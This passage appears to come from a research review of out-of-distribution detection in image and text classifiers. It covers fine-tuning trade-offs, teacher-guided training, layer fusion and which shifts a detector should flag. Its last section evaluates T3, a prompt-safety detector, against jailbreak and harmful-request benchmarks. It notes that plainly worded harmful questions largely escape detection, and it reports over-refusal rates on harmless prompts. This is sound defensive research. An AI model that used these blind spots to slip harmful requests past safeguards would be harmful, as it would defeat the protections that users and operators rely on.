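Plain tuning barely improved detection on ImageNet and more than doubled the error on CIFAR-10. The penalty removed almost all of that increase, but it also raised the full method's error on ImageNet from 19.1% to 22.8%. It therefore reduced the conflict between fitting one task and preserving general features without eliminating it.

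This study offers limited evidence on the main question, because Zhu and colleagues kept CLIP's image network frozen and changed only the text vectors. They also treated known classes in a new style, such as sketches, as normal inputs, so they did not test whether the tuned model could flag known classes from a new source.

### Learning from a frozen teacher

The methods above try to stop a network from losing general features. Teacher-guided training, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* introduced in March 2026, adds them as something the network has to learn. A frozen DINOv2 serves as the teacher, and the classifier is the student. The method has four steps:

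1. Run each training image through the teacher to get a feature vector $u(x)$. Compute the average vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the overall average $\mu$.
2. Find the directions that separate the class averages, and remove them. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the remainder is $u_{\mathrm{dom}}(x)=(I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$.
3. Train the student on the labels as usual, but attach a small extra network $h$ that has to predict this remainder from the student's own features $z$. The total loss is

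$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\left[1-\cos\big(h(z),\,u_{\mathrm{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

4. After training, discard the teacher and the extra network.

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. Suppose two equally common classes have average teacher features of (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). For an image with teacher features (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), the remainder is (0, 0.3, 0.4). The first feature, 0.8, helps identify the class, which the student already learns from the labels. The other two might record staining or brightness, which training on the labels alone does not encourage it to learn.

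Unlike GNOME, the finished detector needs only one network. The researchers tested it on eight single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images and yoga poses. The table shows average false-alarm rates (in percent) when a detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

| Student and score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, guided | New classes, ordinary | New classes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
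| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50, MSP | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.3 | 21.5 | 68.3 | 64.2 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 31.9 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |

With a ResNet-50 as the student, every score improved on both kinds of OOD input. Classification accuracy also rose on rocks, from 66.5% to 74.2%, and on food, from 52.9% to 57.8%, but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. So the two jobs do not always compete for the same capacity. The extra features probably help detect new classes that differ from the known ones in ways that were not useful for predicting the training labels.

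The student did not match its teacher, however. Mahalanobis distance in the frozen DINOv2 had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on other domains, compared with 13.9% for the student. One reason may be that the second step, subtracting the overall average, removes whatever all the training images have in common, such as the general appearance of a tissue slide. The student therefore learns features that vary within its domain, rather than learning directly what makes the domain distinctive. These features also happen to respond to images from elsewhere.

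Choosing $\lambda$ is another difficulty. On satellite images, raising it from 0.5 to 2 cut ReAct's false-alarm rate on other domains from 36.1% to 14.6%. SCALE's rate was lowest at 1, at 10.2%, and rose to 24.5% at 2. Without OOD examples, a user could not reliably find the best value for a particular score. Mahalanobis distance was much less sensitive to $\lambda$, and its rate stayed below 5% throughout.

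Guidance helped least in the case most relevant to modern models, where the student was itself a DINOv2 and already had the features the teacher was supposed to supply. Fine-tuning still raised its false-alarm rate on other domains from 1.1% to 22.3%, and guidance reduced that only to 21.5%. The researchers suggest that guidance adds little when the teacher and student have the same starting point, but that doesn't explain why it failed to preserve the features the student already had. A shorter run might have given a different result, because training lasted for 75 passes through the data, which is long, and early stopping had reduced similar damage in RoBERTa.

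### The link to neural collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* connects the loss of domain information to neural collapse, a pattern observed late in classifier training. Each class's features shrink towards a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. Six such points span only five dimensions, and normal images no longer vary in any others.

This arrangement is ideal for classification, and real networks came close to it on some datasets. Differences between images of the same class made up only 0.9% of the total variance of the features for colon tissue, but 89.5% for rocks, whose photographs vary much more. Teacher-guided training works against the collapse, because the student can't predict differences between images of the same class if all their features are identical. This training raised the effective rank of the features from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to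 47.0 on yoga poses.

But collapse among normal images would not by itself prevent detection, because foreign images could still differ from them in the unused directions. The paper's theorem assumes that the network suppresses those directions for foreign images too.

The supervised contrastive loss explicitly pulls each class together, so it is a useful check on the collapse explanation. With ResNet-50 and Mahalanobis distance, it raised the false-alarm rate on other domains from 25.6% to 32.0%, as expected if collapse is the cause. But the margin loss also pulls classes together, and it greatly improved the detection of film reviews from another source, so tight classes can't be the only cause of the problem.

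### Earlier layers of the same network

Most of these comparisons use the final features, where training on the labels has its strongest effect. Earlier layers may keep more general information, as they did in fine-tuned RoBERTa, where averaging over all layers and tokens made IMDB reviews easy to detect.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (October 2025) examined seven kinds of vision model and found that an earlier layer used alone rarely did better than the last one. For CLIP, the researchers applied the model's final projection to each layer's features and compared the results with the class names. They then averaged the confidence scores from several layers, always including the last.

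With ImageNet as ID data and the base-sized CLIP ViT-B/16, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7% on four OOD sets and from 85.1% to 74.8% on SSB-hard and NINCO. The gains were uneven, with FPR95 falling from 57.3% to 25.5% on the Textures set but rising from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a collection of scenes.

The method chooses its layers without OOD data. For each possible set of layers, it computes the combined scores of normal images, makes a histogram of them, and picks the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. This is only a rule of thumb, since a detector that gave every image the same score would have the lowest entropy but be useless. In the experiments, layers chosen at random did about as well on average, but their results varied much more.

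Combining layers did not help every model. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 hardly changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%, and ViTs trained on labels gained very little. The layers of the smaller CLIP models contained different information but still tended to agree on the class. In label-trained ViTs, neighbouring layers were more redundant and the early ones gave nearly uniform predictions, so averaging over them adds little evidence.

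*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) had more success with label-trained convolutional networks, perhaps because it did not require early layers to predict a class. The method uses the last three stages of the network. At each stage, it finds the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and any class's average feature vector. The final score is the mean of these three similarities. The table compares the method's FPR95 (in percent) with that of MSP.

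| Network and ID data | House numbers, MSP | House numbers, three stages | The other CIFAR set, MSP | The other CIFAR set, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 50.3 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 22.3 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 52.7 | 17.9 | 62.2 | 79.2 |

The new method was much better than MSP at detecting house numbers, which come from a different source. It was no better overall at detecting new classes in similar photographs, and in the last row it was 17 points worse. The two methods use different formulas as well as different layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier stages. Gul and colleagues did find that using three stages worked better on average than using the last one alone for each ID dataset. Equal weights worked better than favouring any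 one stage.

The table shows a trade-off within a single network that resembles the one between frozen and fine-tuned models. Including earlier stages makes the detector more sensitive to the source and can make it less sensitive to new classes. One network may therefore do both jobs, even if its final vector can't, provided that the detector combines several layers well. This would avoid the second pass that GNOME requires, but it depends on whether fine-tuning preserves the earlier layers' representations.

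### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether the trade-off persists by taking one modern network, such as the large DINOv3 or a Qwen3 model, and testing it on both kinds of shift before and after fine-tuning. The new classes should come from the same source as the known ones, as in Adjacent OOD. The inputs from a new source should belong to known classes and have lengths or resolutions similar to those of the original inputs, so that a detector can't succeed just by measuring these properties. Researchers should apply the same detection scores to every version of the network, including a score that uses several layers.

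The fine-tuned versions should cover ordinary training, early stopping, linear probing before fine-tuning, teacher guidance, and training only small added matrices, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaMA. Comparing versions with equal classification accuracy would show whether a method preserves general features or simply learns less about the task.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, fine-tuning DINOv2 lowered the false-alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance from 81.2% to 68.3% on new classes but raised it steeply on images from other domains. The trade-off was therefore still present in a fairly recent model. But this was the smallest DINOv2, and the images from other domains also belonged to other classes.

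*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar drop in detection performance when the training data covers many domains. DINOv2 was the best frozen detector among the general vision models in its comparison, but fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets. The theory of domain feature collapse had suggested that training data as varied as ImageNet would do less harm.

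If the large frozen model detected new classes as well as its fine-tuned copies did, the advantage of label-trained features would have come from weak pretraining. If a gently fine-tuned copy matched the frozen model on new sources and kept its advantage on new classes, that would suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, rather than fine-tuning in general, makes detection of new sources worse. If neither happened, a detector would still need two sets of features, from two networks or from different layers of one.

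## Which shifts a detector should flag

A classifier always gets an input from a new class wrong, because the correct label is not one of its options. It is harder to decide whether a detector should flag a known class in a new style. A network trained on photographs may well label a cartoon of a dog correctly, and researchers disagree about whether flagging the cartoon is a success or a false alarm. General features are usually sensitive to source and style, which is a fault if flagging the cartoon is a false alarm.

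### Two conventions

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats a cartoon of a known class as normal. A full-spectrum test counts only new classes as OOD, so its normal inputs include known classes in new styles and conditions as well as ordinary ID examples. People want a classifier to cope with new styles, and flagging the cartoon discards an answer that may be right. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues follow this convention in COOkeD, as do Zhu and colleagues in their work on CLIP.

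Chen and colleagues follow the opposite convention. For a classifier trained on SST-2, they count IMDB reviews as inputs to flag, because classifiers tend to be less accurate on text from a new source. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the same reason for images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a vision system that learned to recognise cars by day. At night it sees familiar categories but will probably make more mistakes, so a warning would be useful.

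Many papers avoid the question of which shifts a detector should flag. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), for example, uses the standard splits of the OpenOOD benchmark, which sort OOD datasets into near and far by how much they differ in meaning from the training data. These datasets all contain new classes, so a detector's result does not depend on how it would treat a cartoon dog after training on photos of dogs.

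A detector can do well under one convention and poorly under another. Mondal and colleagues tested 21 detection scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using both new classes and known classes in altered form. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the scores. PLF, their own method, applies a piecewise linear function to each feature before computing a confidence score.

| Score | New classes close to known ones | Known classes in art and cartoons | Known classes with blur, noise and similar corruptions | Known classes in newly collected photographs |
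|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 56.4 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 57.3 |
| PLF | 78.2 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 58.1 |

All four scores separated art from ordinary photographs better than they separated new classes from known ones. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the new classes would therefore also reject much of the art. Mondal and colleagues count those rejections as successes, but they would be errors in a full-spectrum test. The network had learned from labels, so task-specific features, like general ones, can respond to style.

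The full set of eight altered versions also included adversarial images and pictures made by image generators. The best score had an average AUROC of 71.7% across all eight, less than four points above plain MSP. On pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, 15 of the 21 scores had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that the generated pictures tended to be rated as more normal than real photographs.

A detector scores better under AUROC for flagging any altered image, including one that the network classified correctly. This matters a good deal for art, some of which the network will classify correctly, but hardly matters for adversarial images, which are made to fool the network.

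### Scoring errors instead of shifts

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. It gives credit for two outcomes: accepting an input that the classifier gets right, and flagging an OOD input that it gets wrong. At a given threshold,

$$\mathrm{OAA}=\frac{n_{\text{accepted and right}}+n_{\text{OOD, flagged and wrong}}}{n_{\text{all inputs}}}$$

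The detector now succeeds only when it accepts a correctly labelled cartoon or flags a wrongly labelled one.

This can change which score looks best. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the largest raw logit separated corrupted images from normal ones with an AUROC of 67.9%, against 64.6% for MSP, and it also did better on art. But MSP had the higher outlier-aware accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, at 66.1% against 65.8%. Though tiny, this difference shows that a score can be better at detecting shifted images without being a better guide to which answers to trust.

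### An example with errors and flags

The FPR95 averages from Chen and colleagues' eight dataset pairs show how much depends on the classifier. Suppose a classifier receives 500 inputs of known classes in a new style and 100 inputs of new classes. It misclassifies 10% of the new-style inputs and, necessarily, all of the new-class inputs, for a total of 150 errors. Suppose also that a detector is equally likely to flag a new-style input whether the classifier got it right or wrong.

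With pretrained features, the detector flags 70.1% of new-style inputs and 29.3% of new-class inputs. It therefore catches about 35 of the 50 new-style errors and 29 of the 100 new-class inputs, or 64 errors in all. It also flags about 315 of the 450 new-style inputs that the classifier got right. The table shows the same calculation for fine-tuned features and for GNOME, and then for a classifier that gets half of the new-style inputs wrong.

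| Detector | Errors caught, of 150 (10% of new-style inputs wrong) | Needless flags | Errors caught, of 350 (50% of new-style inputs wrong) | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features | 64 | 315 | 205 | 175 |
| Fine-tuned features | 76 | 86 | 114 | 48 |
| GNOME | 95 | 284 | 222 | 158 |

If the classifier makes few errors on the new style, pretrained features catch the fewest errors and raise the most needless flags, more than three times as many as fine-tuned features. If the classifier gets half of the new-style inputs wrong, pretrained features catch nearly twice as many errors as fine-tuned features. The two catch the same number when the classifier's error rate on the new style is about 14%.

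GNOME catches the most errors at both error rates, but whether it is worth using depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless flag. At the 10% error rate, it catches 20 more errors than fine-tuned features but raises 198 more needless flags, so it is worth using only if a missed error is at least ten times as harmful as a needless flag. At the 50% error rate, it catches 108 more errors and raises 110 more needless flags, so a missed error need only be about as harmful as a needless flag.

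Outlier-aware accuracy ignores these consequences because it weighs the two outcomes equally. At the 10% error rate, the detector with fine-tuned features would get credit for 440 of the 600 inputs, while a detector that never flagged anything would get credit for 450. Never flagging anything is acceptable when sorting holiday photographs, but it is a poor rule for reading medical scans.

Assuming that a detector flags right and wrong answers equally often probably understates the value of fine-tuned features. A review that lies between the two sentiment classes is far from each class average and hard to classify, so a detector using fine-tuned features should flag errors more often than correct answers. Length, which general features reveal well, is less closely related to whether the classifier is right.

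An operator who expects data from a particular new source can largely decide whether a detector should flag it by labelling about a hundred examples and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. The case for task-agnostic features is stronger for sources the operator hasn't anticipated, because they can't be tested this way.

### Making the classifier cope

Li and colleagues object to the growing preference for detecting natural shifts rather than building models that handle them. Their examples include scans from different hospitals, lane markings in different cities and speech in different accents. These inputs all have correct answers, so a better-trained model could give them.

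In the example above, training that cut the error rate on new-style inputs from 50% to 10% would remove 200 errors without flagging any inputs. GNOME would catch 222 of the original classifier's errors, but someone would have to handle each of them, plus 158 correct answers that it also flagged. For mild shifts that developers can anticipate, improving the classifier is the better use of effort.

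Improving the classifier also makes a style-sensitive detector less useful. The detector's features come from a frozen model and don't change as the classifier improves, so it would keep flagging about 70% of the new-style inputs after the classifier had learned to handle them. To prevent this, the developers would need to add some of those inputs to the detector's examples of normal inputs.

### The view from safety engineering

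A flag can be useful even when the model's answer is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers have argued that it is safe. Chinese road signs are outside the domain of a car designed for the European market. A car designed for American roads leaves its domain when someone imports it to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The safety argument then no longer applies, even if the car's vision system reads every sign correctly.

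The boundary between normal and abnormal inputs depends on whether it is defined by the operational design domain or by the training data. The operational design domain is a written specification, and the training set is only a sample of what it covers. A rare road sign that appears in a handful of training images is inside the domain but unfamiliar to the model. A detector that compares inputs with the training data would flag it, and the right response might be to collect more pictures of that sign.

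Hodge and colleagues also warn against equating "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". An autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely, although nobody can guarantee this in advance. Inputs that pass the detector can also be unsafe, they note, because a component that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. They recommend specifying the detector's requirement as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. This requires deciding which inputs count as false alarms, and the two conventions differ on this.

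A blurred road sign and a sign that was missing from the training data may also need different responses. Blur can come from a damaged or dirty camera, which is worth fixing before it causes errors. A new sign should be added to the training data, and until the model is retrained, the car may have to slow down or hand over control. A detector that outputs one number cannot distinguish between the two cases.

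### Reporting the kind of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors should report what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose normal inputs cluster around the centre of a plane and the detection score is the distance from the centre. An input five units to the right gets the same score as one five units up, although they are unusual in different ways. The paper proves more generally that, for almost any single score, there are two different OOD distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no test based on that score can tell them apart.

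The theorem proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show whether blurred photographs and new classes form one. The researchers therefore compared the scores that real detectors gave to several kinds of OOD image, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Their order was also similar across detectors, with mirror-image photographs close to normal and butterflies and handwritten digits further away.

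Their alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from normal images. DISC adds noise to an input at several levels, has the model remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions on features including individual pixels, local structure, texture and overall appearance. With $N$ noise levels and $M$ comparisons, each input gets $N\times M$ numbers instead of one. A small network trained on labelled examples then uses those numbers to identify the kind of shift.

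The table shows how often, in percent, the network identified the right kind of OOD input. Each ID dataset had five kinds, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Information given to the network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single standard score | 52.9 | 23.5 |
| All the standard scores together | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| DISC | 71.3 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, giving the network all the standard scores worked as well as DISC, so most of the gain there came from keeping several numbers instead of one. On ImageNet, the standard scores carried little information about the kind of shift even when combined, and DISC did much better.

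The kinds of shift in these tests were individual datasets and alterations, such as pictures of butterflies or photographs with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, so the experiment doesn't show that DISC can tell new classes from new styles in general. The network also needs labelled examples of each kind, and it would label an unforeseen kind as one of those it was trained on. DISC is slower than ordinary detectors because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels.

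GNOME already computes separate distances in the general and the tuned features before averaging them, and these two distances could serve the same purpose. In the invented sentiment example, the long positive review stood out only in the general features and the short neutral sentence only in the tuned ones. A system that kept both distances could send the long review to someone who checks the source of the data and the neutral sentence to someone who maintains the list of classes. It could also ignore alarms raised only by the general features if the classifier handled long reviews well. Real inputs would often be harder to sort, especially those that differ in both source and class.

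### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

A detector that flags unusual prompts to a language model can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat safety as OOD detection. Their system, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags any that differ too much from them. They argue that this should catch new kinds of attack, because a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards has to depart from natural language.

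T3 uses about 40,000 safe examples from three public collections of instructions and conversations. It turns each prompt into vectors with three general text encoders, which it does not train further, so its features are task-agnostic. For each encoder, it computes four measures of how the prompt fits among the safe examples. Two depend on whether the prompt falls within the normal neighbourhoods of safe texts and, if so, how many. The other two count the safe texts that fall within the prompt's own neighbourhood. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the other prompts in the batch, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch.

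This gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 then fits a standard model of normal data to the numbers for safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around those numbers. Its training uses no harmful examples. When built into software that runs language models, T3 checked the output every 20 tokens and slowed generation by 6% or less.

The table compares the support-vector version with PolyGuard, a specialised safety model. False alarms are the share of safe prompts that a system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

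| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard, AUROC | PolyGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4 | 2.0 | 78.3 | 53.2 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8 | 17.3 | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench (misuse requests) | 86.2 | 45.4 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8 | 87.6 | 80.7 | 72.7 |
| XSTest (short, plainly worded harmful questions) | 58.0 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 87.1 |

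T3 did far better on offensive tweets and AdvBench, and far worse on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful requests use ordinary wording. An AUROC of 58% is not much better than guessing. The version with a mixture of Gaussians did better on both sets, at 72.8% and 67.9%, but was still well behind PolyGuard. General features usually have this weakness. A harmful question phrased like any other resembles a new class from a familiar source, and T3 isn't trained to treat harm as the difference that matters.

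The closest test of the opposite mistake, flagging harmless inputs, is OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse because they sound dangerous. T3 flagged 22% to 25% of them, depending on the version, compared with 53% for PolyGuard and 15% for Llama Guard 3, another specialised model. This is a respectable result, but it still means refusing more than a fifth of these requests. The prompts are unusual mainly in their subject, so the test is weaker evidence of how T3 handles harmless requests in slang, in computer code or with odd formatting.

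Most of the tests cannot distinguish detecting harm from detecting a change of source, because the safe prompts came from the same collections as T3's training examples, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere. A detector could do very well on OffensEval just by separating tweets from instructions to an assistant. A frozen RoBERTa perfectly separated newsgroup posts from image captions, even though the captions were not harmful.

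The results in other languages have the same problem. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained only on English, had an AUROC of about 98% on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. The safe prompts came from the same English collections, so a detector that flagged everything in German would also have scored well on the German test. The results therefore don't establish their conclusion that harmful content looks similar in all of these languages.

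Also testing T3 on harmless texts from the same sources would show how much its success depends on the texts being harmful. For the German test, these should be ordinary German requests. OffensEval already includes inoffensive tweets, so T3's false-alarm rate on them would be easy to measure.
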